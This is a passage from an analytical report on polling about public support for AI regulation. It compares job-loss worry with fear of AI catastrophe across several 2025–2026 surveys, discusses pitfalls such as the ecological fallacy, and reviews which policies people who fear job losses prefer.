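| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (may be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support. Adding it to a model that already included trust raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for a slowdown and from 20% to 46% for bans.

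People's habit of agreeing with survey statements could explain some of this, especially for bans. The slowdown measure is less vulnerable to that habit because it includes a reversed statement, and perceived risk did predict it a little less well, though the link was still strong at 0.49.

A simple cross-tabulation would have missed the link between trust in government and support for AI restrictions. On its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for a slowdown (−0.05) or for bans (−0.01). The link became positive only after the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant. People who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and trust in companies went with less support for a slowdown, so the two associations roughly canceled out.

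With job worry, the error could easily go the other way. Bullock and colleagues included no question about jobs in their risk measure, but someone who expected to lose her job may well have agreed that AI could harm her personally. The correlation between perceived risk and support for bans was 0.64. If job worry had a correlation of 0.5 with perceived risk and no link of its own to support for bans, it would still have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 with that support. A pollster would then find that people worried about their jobs were clearly more likely to back a ban, even though only their view of AI's danger affected their support.

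Settling the matter would take a survey with separate questions about job loss and catastrophe, and a model that includes the answers to both. The four statements don't even separate catastrophe from other kinds of harm, because the researchers averaged answers about extinction with answers about personal harm. Their results therefore show that people who think AI is dangerous want to slow or ban it, but not which danger they have in mind.

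### Safety, innovation and occupation in seven countries

The largest study is more recent and includes the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The main part was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in three ways:

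- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- The regulation would apply at either the national or the international level.

Because the features were assigned at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The 12-point figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The effect of a safety purpose was 17 points in the United States and 22 in the United Kingdom, but only 1 in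 China.

The workplace questions are the most relevant to job worry. Before answering them, respondents read that AI was replacing people in call centers, warehouses, accounting, translation and programming, and that some feared it could replace many jobs. The preference for safety was 12 points, about the same as for policing (12) and warfare (14). Respondents also preferred government over technology firms by about 5 points for policing and 3 for warfare, but they showed no clear preference for government on the workplace questions. If thinking about job loss made people want the government to control AI, their preference for government should have been at least as strong for the workplace as for policing and warfare.

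The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concern about jobs, because workplaces differ from battlefields in many other ways. "Safety" is also ambiguous, since someone who has just read about layoffs may well take people's safety against AI harms to mean not getting fired. A preference for safety over innovation in the workplace is therefore weak evidence of support for testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

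Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3. They then estimated how support differed between groups, controlling for country, age, gender, education, income, political views, trust and knowledge of AI.

| Comparison | Difference in support (points on the 7-point scale) | Standard error |
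|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk, compared with an opportunity | +0.634 | 0.074 |
| See AI as neither, compared with an opportunity | −0.212 | 0.071 |
| Professionals and managers, compared with people outside the labor force | −0.084 | 0.082 |
| Skilled non-manual workers, compared with people outside the labor force | −0.006 | 0.079 |
| Manual workers, compared with people outside the labor force | −0.085 | 0.086 |

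Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that is at least about twice its standard error. The two differences in perceived risk are well above that threshold, and none of the differences in occupation is close to it. Allowing for sampling error, the difference between manual workers and people outside the labor force is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a point.

Lundgren and Tallberg find the result for occupation notable, given the debate about job displacement, and think it suggests that people in all kinds of jobs share this concern. That is possible, and other surveys find that job worry is widespread. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes a poll in which 53% had this fear, with little difference by age, gender or education. But the result would fit just as well if people in some occupations worried much more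 than people in others, and job worry had no effect on support for regulation. The survey didn't measure job worry, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Occupation is a poor measure of job worry, because the category of professionals and managers can include both a translator who has lost half her clients to AI and a surgeon who hasn't lost any. The analysis also holds perceived risk constant. If people in threatened occupations support regulation because they see AI as more of a risk, their support is counted as an effect of perceived risk rather than occupation.

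The result counts against a simple explanation based on self-interest. People outside the labor force, such as retirees and students, have no current job to lose, yet they supported regulation about as much as workers did. If worry about one's own job were a major reason for supporting regulation, workers should have been more supportive, unless some other factor offset the effect. Worry about jobs nationally could still affect support.

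The effect of perceived risk is also hard to interpret, because the question asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society. Someone who expects mass unemployment and someone who expects extinction could both give the highest answer, so the 0.634 could come from worry about jobs, catastrophic risk, surveillance or any mixture of these. Many people who saw AI as an opportunity also wanted regulation, and as a group they supported it more than people who saw AI as neither an opportunity nor a risk. This is partly why the simple correlation between perceived risk and support was only 0.11.

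One survey question comes close to measuring personal job worry. Just before the workplace choices, respondents who expected AI in the workplace to affect them said whether the effect would be positive or negative. Those who expected a negative effect more strongly preferred safety to innovation. This individual-level evidence supports the idea that job worry and a preference for safety go together.

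But the same pattern appeared for policing and warfare. People who expected AI in warfare to affect them badly also preferred safety more strongly, and few of them can have been thinking about their jobs. The simplest explanation is that some people are uneasy about AI wherever they encounter it. Worry about jobs might add to that unease, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't design their survey to separate the two.

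The experiment did show a social difference that the comparison of occupations had not. The effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller among an elite, defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, than among people with none of the three. Yet highly educated and high-income people were more likely to agree that AI requires regulation at all, by about 0.6 points on the scale in each case. So wanting regulation and wanting safety to be its purpose are different attitudes, and a poll that measures only the first may give a wrong picture of who would support a frontier safety rule.

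### What the Annenberg surveys show by age, party and AI use

When no table divides people by job worry, a common shortcut is to compare groups. If job worry leads to support for regulation, groups with more job worry should also be more likely to say the government has done too little. This is easy to try with the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, because the Center asked about both subjects in each.

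The table below compares them. The first column covers only people with jobs, since 73% of people aged 65 and over weren't working and couldn't lose a job to AI. The two parties' figures in that column are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement, and the rest are calculated from its published percentages. The table omits independents because there were few of them and the center counted them differently across its reports.

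| Group | Workers worried about their own job or hours, spring | Government has done too little, spring | Expect AI to be bad for jobs, summer | Government has done too little, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 77% | 66% | 80% |
| Republicans | 32% | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| Age 18–29 | 33% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| Age 30–49 | 48% | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Age 50–64 | 40% | 65% | 60% | 67% |
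| Age 65 and over | 31% | 73% | 50% | 70% |
| Didn't use AI in the past month | 46% | 67% | 58% | 71% |
| Light users | 39% | 70% | 59% | 70% |
| Heavy users | 42% | 60% | 57% | 63% |

The shortcut of comparing parties supports the idea that people who fear for jobs also back the rules. Democrats were more worried about jobs in both ways, and were far more likely to say the government had done too little.

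Across the four age groups, support for more regulation rose as worry about one's own job fell. Workers aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, but their age group was the least likely to want more regulation. People aged 65 and over were the least worried and the most likely to want it. The 16-point difference in support between these two age groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but by the summer it had shrunk to 6 points, which chance could explain.

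Across age groups, worry about jobs nationally is not consistently linked to support for regulation. In the summer, adults under 30 were the most likely both to expect AI to be bad for jobs and to want more regulation, but the oldest group was the least likely to expect harm to jobs and the second most likely to want more regulation. Grouping people by AI use doesn't show a clear link either. Heavy users were less likely than others to want more regulation, but they had almost the same expectations about jobs.

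Among the 1,330 people surveyed, job worry appears to increase support for regulation if we look only at party, but to reduce it if we look only at age and personal job worry.

Other polls don't resolve the disagreement. In March 2026, a Vanderbilt University poll found that young people were much more worried than people of retirement age about what AI would do to their job security. But support for regulating AI was almost the same, at 56% among people under 30 and 58% among people aged 65 and over, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

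Polls differ on which age groups worry most about jobs nationally. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports almost no difference among age groups under 65. In June, 72% to 74% of each of these groups expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 63% of people aged 65 and over.

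The partisan pattern is also uncertain. The survey firm Verasight found that 78% of Americans were concerned about job loss, and this concern varied less between demographic groups than anything else in its survey. Yet Democrats wanted considerably more regulation than Republicans. If both parties worry about jobs equally, that worry can't explain their disagreement about regulation.

### Why groups can mislead about individuals

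Accurate percentages for groups can still lead to wrong conclusions about individuals, because groups differ in many ways besides the one being studied. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. People aged 65 and over have less reason to worry about their own jobs, but they may have other reasons to want regulation, such as fear of scams or less familiarity with AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the oldest group scored 0.6 points higher than the youngest on a scale of support for regulation, even with occupation and perceived risk held constant.

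Job worry could increase support within every age group even though the more worried group is less supportive overall. An invented example shows how, using 100 middle-aged people and 100 older people with the same total support as the 30–49 and 65-and-over groups had in the spring.

| Invented group | Worried people who want more regulation | Unworried people who want more regulation | Everyone who wants more regulation |
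|---|---|---|---|
| 100 middle-aged people | 33 of 50 (66%) | 24 of 50 (48%) | 57% |
| 100 older people | 26 of 30 (87%) | 47 of 70 (67%) | 73% |

In both groups, people worried about jobs are about 20 percentage points more likely than the unworried to want more regulation. The middle-aged group has more worried people but less overall support, because its members are less likely to want more regulation whether or not they are worried. Comparing only the two groups' totals would suggest that job worry reduces support, which is false within each group.

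The comparison by party can mislead in the other direction. Suppose job worry makes no difference within either party, so that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans want more regulation whether or not they are worried. Suppose also that each party has the same number of workers, and that 50% of the Democrats and 32% of the Republicans are worried, as in the spring survey. About 68% of worried workers would then want more regulation, compared with 63% of the unworried, because more of the worried workers are Democrats. Party alone would produce this gap of four to five points.

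This gives a rough standard for judging a real cross-tabulation, if somebody publishes one. A gap of four or five points on this question would not show that job worry matters, because party could account for all of it. Party alone could not explain a gap of 20 points, though general pessimism about AI might still explain much of it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so it could do more than a single cross-tabulation. Among people who gave the same answer about regulation in the spring, it could check whether those worried about their jobs had become more likely by the summer to say that the government had done too little. An existing desire for regulation could not so easily be the cause of the job worry in that comparison, though party and general pessimism could still explain a difference. The total share who said "too little" rose by only about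 three points between the surveys, which could be chance, so the comparison would detect only a fairly strong effect.

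## How people worried about jobs differ from people worried about catastrophe

About 70% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Far fewer expect it to end humanity. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humans extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Because the two shares add up to just under 100%, it's possible that everyone who expects extinction also expects job losses, or that none of them do. In the first case, the people who fear catastrophe may simply be the most anxious part of a public that dislikes AI in general, while in the second they are a separate group that happens to agree with people worried about jobs.

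Hardly any surveys have asked the same people about both job loss and catastrophe, so most comparisons have to use separate polls, some about jobs and others about catastrophe or AI's dangers in general.

### Age, sex, education and income

Age separates the two worries more clearly than the other three traits do. In 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The same two age groups differed by only 10 points in their expectations about jobs in Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey. Worry about one's own job is highest at ages 30 to 49. But YouGov's poll is three years old, and young people's views have been changing quickly. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026.

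Women are more uneasy than men about AI in general, but not noticeably more worried about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, while the two sexes had similar levels of concern about job loss. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, reports that women are "2.2 times more concerned about AI than men", a far larger difference than Pew's figures suggest. Pew's list of specific concerns didn't include catastrophe, so it's unclear whether women worry more than men about that.

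Education doesn't separate the two worries either. Job worry now rises with education. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). People with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more worried about job loss than people with a high school education or less. *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, describes a survey in which more educated people also worried more about AI's wider effects.

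In 2019, *General attitudes toward AI*, by the research organization GovAI, reported that 57% of Americans with four-year degrees supported developing AI, compared with 29% of those with a high school education or less. GovAI suggested that less educated people were less supportive because automation threatened them more. That explanation is harder to believe now that the most educated people are the most worried about jobs.

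The evidence is mixed on whether people with lower incomes worry more about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on Seismic's survey of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, in which people with lower incomes were more concerned about both jobs and AI's harms in general. However, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026), which used Pew's data from August 2024 to sort 5,255 Americans into four groups by their attitudes to AI, found that people with higher incomes were slightly less likely to be in the least concerned group.

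Even taken together, these traits barely predict how much people worry about AI, let alone which dangers they have in mind. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, recruited online, about 16 possible harms from AI. Age, sex, education, income, politics, religion and self-rated knowledge of AI together explained only 8% of the variation in people's average level of concern.

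### AI use and fear for one's own job

In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI a lot feared it less. Job loss worried 54% of people who used AI at work every day and 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. The roughly 6% of the sample who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms listed, including AI "going rogue". If heavy users worry less about all these harms, AI use doesn't distinguish people who fear job loss from people who fear catastrophe.

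Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They asked each worker for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Workers who used generative AI at work gave a higher average (25%) than those who didn't (18%).

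The averages are a poor guide to the typical worker because a small number of people with very high estimates pulled them up. Fifty-three percent of non-users and 40% of users put their risk below 5%, while about one user in ten thought losing the job was more likely than not. The answers may also be too high. In 2024, workers told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they had a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, or about 24% over two years. If both sets of estimates were right, AI would account for nearly all of that risk.

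Differences between workers' estimates are more informative than the overall level. Among people who used AI at work, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even after accounting for broad occupation, age, sex, race and education. Hartley and colleagues also split the users at the median estimate. In the more fearful half, 17% used AI for programming and 34% for writing, compared with 13% and 49% in the less fearful half.

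The researchers' explanation is that people learn from watching AI do their work. A programmer who sees a model write working code has seen it do the central part of her job, whereas a manager who uses it to tidy emails mostly saves time. But workers who already fear for their jobs might use AI more to keep up, and the survey can't rule this out.

Actual job losses don't seem to explain the fear. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on the rate at which people left employment. Their postings data end in February 2025 and their employment data at the end of that year, so later layoffs could change this result. They also cite studies that did find losses among young and entry-level workers.

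The two surveys can both be right because they measured different things. Anthropic asked people, including those without jobs, whether job loss was one of the AI harms that worried them. Hartley and colleagues asked workers to estimate their own risk of losing a job, and someone can put that risk at 25% without being very worried about it. Using AI might make people calmer about its effect on the country but less sure of their own jobs.

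In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, heavy AI users and non-users differed little in either kind of job worry, which supports neither half of this explanation. But Annenberg measured all AI use, not just use at work, so its heavy users include people who use AI only for things like planning holidays.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it sells AI to employers. It suggests that experience with AI may make job loss seem less of a threat, but the 16-point gap doesn't show that, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. Anthropic concedes this about its heaviest users, attributing their lower worry mostly to the outlook of early adopters. There is little reason to doubt the percentages, since YouGov collected the data and some of the results are unflattering to Anthropic.

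The heaviest users were less worried, but 74% of them still wanted government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public. They were much less inclined to say that AI development should slow down or stop. Low worry therefore seems to reduce support for a pause but not for regulation in general.

### Trust in institutions and in AI companies

Distrust of AI companies is too common to tell the two groups apart. Only 15% of Anthropic's respondents trusted these companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. In the same survey, 64% were worried about job loss. Even if everyone who trusted the companies was in that 64%, at least three quarters of the people worried about job loss didn't trust them. Most people who fear catastrophe presumably don't either.

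For many people, fearing for jobs and distrusting AI companies are nearly the same belief. In May 2026, 78% of Americans told CBS News that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI in order to replace human workers. Older people have much less to fear for their own jobs, yet 80% of those aged 65 and over held this view, compared with 72% of those under 30. Respondents seem to have been judging the companies more than describing a threat to themselves.

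Distrust of other institutions also goes with worry about jobs. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, sorted people into four classes by their demographics, economic outlook, political attitudes and trust in institutions, without using their answers about AI. The class with low trust and a gloomy view of the economy was the most afraid of losing jobs to AI in all four survey years, 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. The first three surveys came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the fear in those years can't have had much to do with today's AI.

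Trippenbach and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Europe and the United States. They think people who feel the system works against them see AI as one more part of that system, along with insecure work and unaccountable technology companies. In their survey, 42% believed AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% believed they did. The explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from who worries and didn't test it directly.

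### Seismic's two most promising segments

The strongest evidence that these are two separate groups comes from the same survey. In June 2025, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of the five countries. Fifteen of the questions paired opposite statements about AI or the world in general, and respondents moved a slider towards the one they agreed with more.

The researchers first used principal component analysis to reduce the fifteen answers to a smaller set of scores. The first score is the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person. Each later score accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first three scores accounted for 49% of the total variation.

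They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the scores. This model describes the population as a mix of bell-shaped clusters, with the center, size and spread of each chosen to make the observed scores most likely. It gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the researchers assigned people to their most probable one. They chose twenty clusters, or segments, using a criterion that balances fit against complexity.

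From these twenty, Seismic picked five that it considered ready for civic action, and Trippenbach and colleagues concentrate on two.

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Background | Highly educated, with mid-level office jobs, often technical | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
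| Own job | Twice as likely as average to say AI could soon do almost everything they do | Feel less vulnerable than others |
| Attitude to AI | Keen users, more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children | Wary of new technology, and tend to distrust AI developers |
| Main worries | Their jobs, finances and future well-being | Future generations, AI decisions in warfare (57%) and politics (54%), human relationships (49%) |
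| Political activity | Protests and other civic action | Voting and signing petitions |

The two segments differ as the theory of two publics predicts. The Tech-Positive Urbanites like AI and fear for their own jobs. The World Guardians feel safe at work but worry about society. They are also the segment most likely to say there is too little regulation of AI (60%), which shows that people can want more regulation without fearing for their own jobs.

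But the World Guardians only approximate people worried about catastrophe. Someone may object to AI making decisions in warfare because it could lead to a catastrophe, or because they think a machine shouldn't decide whom to kill. The segment is also slightly older than average, whereas fear of extinction was highest among the young in YouGov's poll. World Guardians also raised job losses as a concern, though they stand out for worrying about other people's jobs and not their own.

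Seismic chose these segments partly because their members vote, protest and sign petitions, so the segments also can't show whether job worry makes people politically active. Together they make up roughly a tenth of the adults in the five countries. A cashier who dreads being replaced and has never been to a protest probably belongs to one of the fifteen segments the report passes over. The exercise was meant to find an audience, and Trippenbach and colleagues use it to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction.

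The way Seismic chose the segments could also exaggerate the contrast between them. A segment qualified if its members were politically active and either were more concerned about some aspect of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. Suppose there are 16 active segments, of which four feel exposed at work and four have broad concerns about AI. If the two traits are unrelated, one segment has both, so seven qualify. Only one of the four that feel exposed has broad concerns, while all of the three that don't feel exposed do, because otherwise they wouldn't have qualified. Fear for one's job would appear to crowd out broader concern, even though the two are unrelated across all 16 segments.

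A mixture model also produces clusters even when the public doesn't divide into groups, because it can fit a smooth but lopsided spread of opinion with many overlapping bell curves. Seismic wrote questions meant to polarize people, which made such a spread more likely to look like division.

### AI experts

AI experts show that a group can want stricter regulation without worrying much about jobs. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults with a survey of 1,013 U.S.-based experts who had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences.

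| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More concerned that government will regulate too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |

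The share of experts highly concerned about job loss was 31 percentage points lower than the public's, but the share who feared too little regulation was only about four points lower. Experts differ from the public in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure how much job worry adds to support for regulation. Experts may have other reasons to want regulation, such as knowing how often AI systems make mistakes.

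The comparison also shows that people can worry about one AI risk without worrying as much about another. The experts were as concerned as the public about bias and inaccurate information, but much less concerned about jobs. McClain and colleagues caution that the experts who answered may not represent the whole profession. The results don't show whether the experts feared catastrophe, because it wasn't on the list.

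### One public or two

Among ordinary people, worries about AI tend to rise and fall together. Rafe and colleagues used questions about six concerns: job loss, bias, impersonation, misuse of personal data, inaccurate information and loss of human connection. They measured how closely the answers were related on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). Every pair scored between 0.33 and 0.45, and the pairs that included job loss scored between 0.33 and 0.38.

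They then looked for groups of people with similar answers to these six questions and three others, on excitement about AI, trust in AI, and regulation. People in the largest group, 43% of the public, most often answered "very concerned" to each of the six questions. In a second group (29%), the most common answer to each was "extremely concerned", and in a third (18%), it was "somewhat concerned". The remaining 11% gave mixed answers and were the least concerned overall. Rafe and colleagues describe the groups as qualitatively distinct, but three of the four differ mainly in how worried their members are, and no group was worried about jobs but relaxed about the other concerns.

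Demand for regulation rose with worry, though it barely differed between the two most worried groups. The share who thought the government would not go far enough in regulating AI was 44% among the "somewhat concerned", 65% among the "very concerned" and 67% among the "extremely concerned". Job worry on its own was only weakly related to this opinion, at 0.11 on the same scale, and the other five concerns scored between 0.09 and 0.17. Fear for jobs therefore seems to have no special connection with wanting regulation.

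Pew's questions left out catastrophe, but Travis M. asked about 16 concerns, including job losses, superintelligence, handing control to AI, and weaponized drones. All 16 were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. This is a fairly strong relationship, but if worries follow a bell curve, about a third of the people with above-average worry about one danger would not be above average on another.

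Travis M. also treats it as separate evidence that a single underlying factor accounts for about 50% of the variation in the answers, but this almost restates the correlation between answers. If 16 questions all correlate at 0.48 with one another, the largest factor must account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variation.

The true correlation could be stronger than 0.48, because people don't answer survey questions consistently. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people twice, about four months apart, what impact AI would have on the country, their answers correlated at only 0.64. If answers about specific concerns are equally unstable, the correlation between the underlying worries would be about 0.48 / 0.64, or 0.75.

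It could also be weaker, because some people choose high numbers on any scale. The most alarmed group in Rafe and colleagues' study also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious local problems than the other groups did. These people may be anxious by temperament or may just tend to give high ratings, and neither has much to do with AI.

The evidence suggests that people worried about jobs and people worried about catastrophe are mostly the same people, who are uneasy about AI in general. Those who worry about the country's jobs also tend to worry about nearly everything else AI might do. People who fear for their own jobs are a partial exception. Their fear depends more on the work they do and on what they have seen AI do, and some of them otherwise like the technology. Only Travis M.'s small online survey covers both job loss and superintelligence, so the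 conclusion about catastrophe is much less secure than the one about other harms.

If worry about jobs and worry about catastrophe come from one general unease about AI, any bad news about AI could add to support for frontier safety rules, and job worry is a sign of that support more than a cause of it. If two separate groups hold these worries, their agreement on the rules is more fragile, because people worried about jobs might lose interest once the government offered them income protection.

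Travis M.'s data could already provide a first test. If there are two publics, concern about job losses should correlate closely with concern about inequality, and concern about superintelligence with concern about losing control to AI, while correlations across the two pairs should be clearly weaker. If there is a single unease, all the correlations should be about equally strong.

A better test would measure both worries in the same people before and after events that concern only one of the dangers, such as a large company replacing thousands of workers with AI or an AI system escaping its developer's control. Either event would raise both worries if they come from a single unease about AI, but only the worry it concerns if they belong to two separate publics.

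Researchers could also ask about specific policies and control for each person's average level of concern. If job worry then predicted support for retraining but not licensing, and fear of catastrophe predicted the reverse, the two worries would be politically separate even in people who have both.

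## Which policies people worried about jobs choose

Most frontier safety rules would do little for employment. To help people who fear for jobs, a government could instead pay those who lose their work, train them for other work, or make it more expensive for employers to replace workers with AI.

| Policy | Effect on job loss | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation, such as unemployment pay or a basic income | None, but losing a job hurts less | None |
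| Adaptation, such as retraining | None directly, but people find other work sooner if there is any | None |
| Slowing or taxing automation | Fewer or later losses | Little, because developers can keep building more powerful models |
| Testing or licensing frontier models | None, unless the rule happens to hold back a model that would have replaced workers | Lower, if the rule works |
| A pause on more powerful models | Delays the losses that new models would cause | Delays it |

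A pause in AI development delays both job loss and the arrival of more dangerous models, but employers could keep replacing people with the models already on the market. A tax on automation slows the replacement of workers by both current and future models, but leaves developers free to build more dangerous ones. Someone who cares only about jobs should therefore prefer the tax to the pause.

Research on automation and work tends to leave out frontier safety rules. In *Policy interventions for the future of work*, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner (2025) sort the possible responses into compensation, investment in skills, and "steering", which covers taxes on technology and limits on working hours. A rule that requires developers to check whether a model can help build a bioweapon fits none of these categories.

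### People who see AI as a threat to workers

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing what people who are pessimistic about AI and work want from the government. YouGov surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians for the study in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that used generative AI. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, to the quality and price of its products and the demand for them, and to its workers' skills, wages, employment and inequality.

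The researchers sorted people with latent class analysis, which resembles the mixture model that Seismic used but works on multiple-choice answers. It assumes that the public consists of a few hidden classes, each with its own probability of giving each answer. Within a class, knowing one of a person's answers doesn't help to predict the others, so the probabilities multiply. If class *k* makes up a share π*ₖ* of the public, the chance that a random person gives a particular set of eight answers is a sum over all the classes:

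P(*a*₁, …, *a*₈) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* × P(*a*₁ | *k*) × … × P(*a*₈ | *k*)

A program estimates the shares and probabilities that best fit the real answers, then uses each person's answers to calculate her most likely class. In an invented example, pessimists and optimists are two classes of equal size. Among pessimists, 80% expect lower wages and 90% expect less hiring. Among optimists, the figures are 30% and 60%. Then 72% of pessimists and 18% of optimists expect both, so the probability that someone who expects both is a pessimist is 72 / (72 + 18), or 80%.

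Borwein and colleagues chose four classes because adding more improved the fit by less and less. The largest is the threat class, which they call Substituters (37.5% of respondents). These people expect AI to replace workers' skills, cut wages and hiring, raise prices and make products worse, while companies profit. Complementers (33.5%) expect AI to make workers better at their jobs and to improve products. Another 17% mostly didn't know, and 12% expected AI to make little difference.

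Complementers also tended to expect less hiring. A pollster who asks only whether AI will reduce the number of jobs therefore counts many people from both classes as pessimists, even though they want different things from the government.

The survey showed this by asking respondents to choose up to three policies from a list of ten:

- funding retraining programs, or investing in education and training
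- expanding social spending such as unemployment benefits, or introducing a basic income
- reducing high-skilled immigration, reducing low-skilled immigration, or restricting trade
- regulating AI, taxing automation and AI, or subsidizing exposed companies to protect jobs.

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues conclude that people who see AI as a threat prefer delaying job loss over helping workers adapt.

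Substituters chose retraining less often than Complementers, but they don't necessarily dislike it. Across the classes, regulating AI and retraining workers were the two most popular policies. The limit of three choices also exaggerates the contrast, because someone who picked a tax, regulation and lower immigration couldn't also pick retraining, even if they liked the idea.

It is unclear what Substituters meant by regulating AI. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes them as supporters of "heavy AI regulation", but the survey option was only to regulate AI, without saying how or for what purpose. The paper counts this option among the policies against job loss, and respondents had just answered eight questions about a company and its workers, so some were probably thinking of limits on layoffs. Others may have had safety tests in mind.

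The Substituters may also just be uneasy about AI in general. The analysis controls for age, education, income and other background traits, but not for other fears about AI. Still, it links beliefs about AI's economic effects to support for regulation in the same individuals, which few surveys do.

The same November 2023 survey also included a conjoint experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues report the experiment in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. Respondents saw scenarios in which generative AI or offshoring changed both jobs and prices, and they reacted to price changes at least as strongly as to changes in employment. This comparison depends on the sizes of the price changes and job losses the researchers chose, but it suggests that many people would accept some job losses for cheaper goods.

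Substituters expect AI to raise prices. If they are right, slowing AI costs them nothing as shoppers. Some of them might lose interest in delaying it if AI made things noticeably cheaper.

*Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) found that support for AI fell when the scenarios included job losses. It fell more among Republicans than among Democrats, who were generally optimistic about AI even when it displaced workers. Democrats now want more regulation than Republicans do, even though job losses troubled them less, at least in 2023.

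### When people can support everything

Churchill and colleagues used a YouGov survey of 1,035 Australians from May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Respondents could agree with as many of six possible responses to technological change as they liked. Support was highest for expanding access to university (83%), retraining older workers (78%) and expanding vocational training (74%). It was 70% for a basic income for workers facing possible job loss, 47% for limiting working hours to share out the work, and 43% for taxing robots or technology companies.

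The gap in agreement between the basic income (70%) and the tax (43%) is doubtful, because both had the same average score, 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is possible but would be odd.

The researchers then estimated how support varied with two beliefs about the next five years: that technology will replace some jobs, and that it will make some jobs safer, less tedious and easier to combine with home life. In the table, 0.22 means that among people of similar age, sex, income, education and other background, those who scored one point higher on a belief scored 0.22 points higher on support.

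| Belief | Training | Basic income | Robot tax | Limit on working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology will replace some jobs | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.11 (may be chance) |
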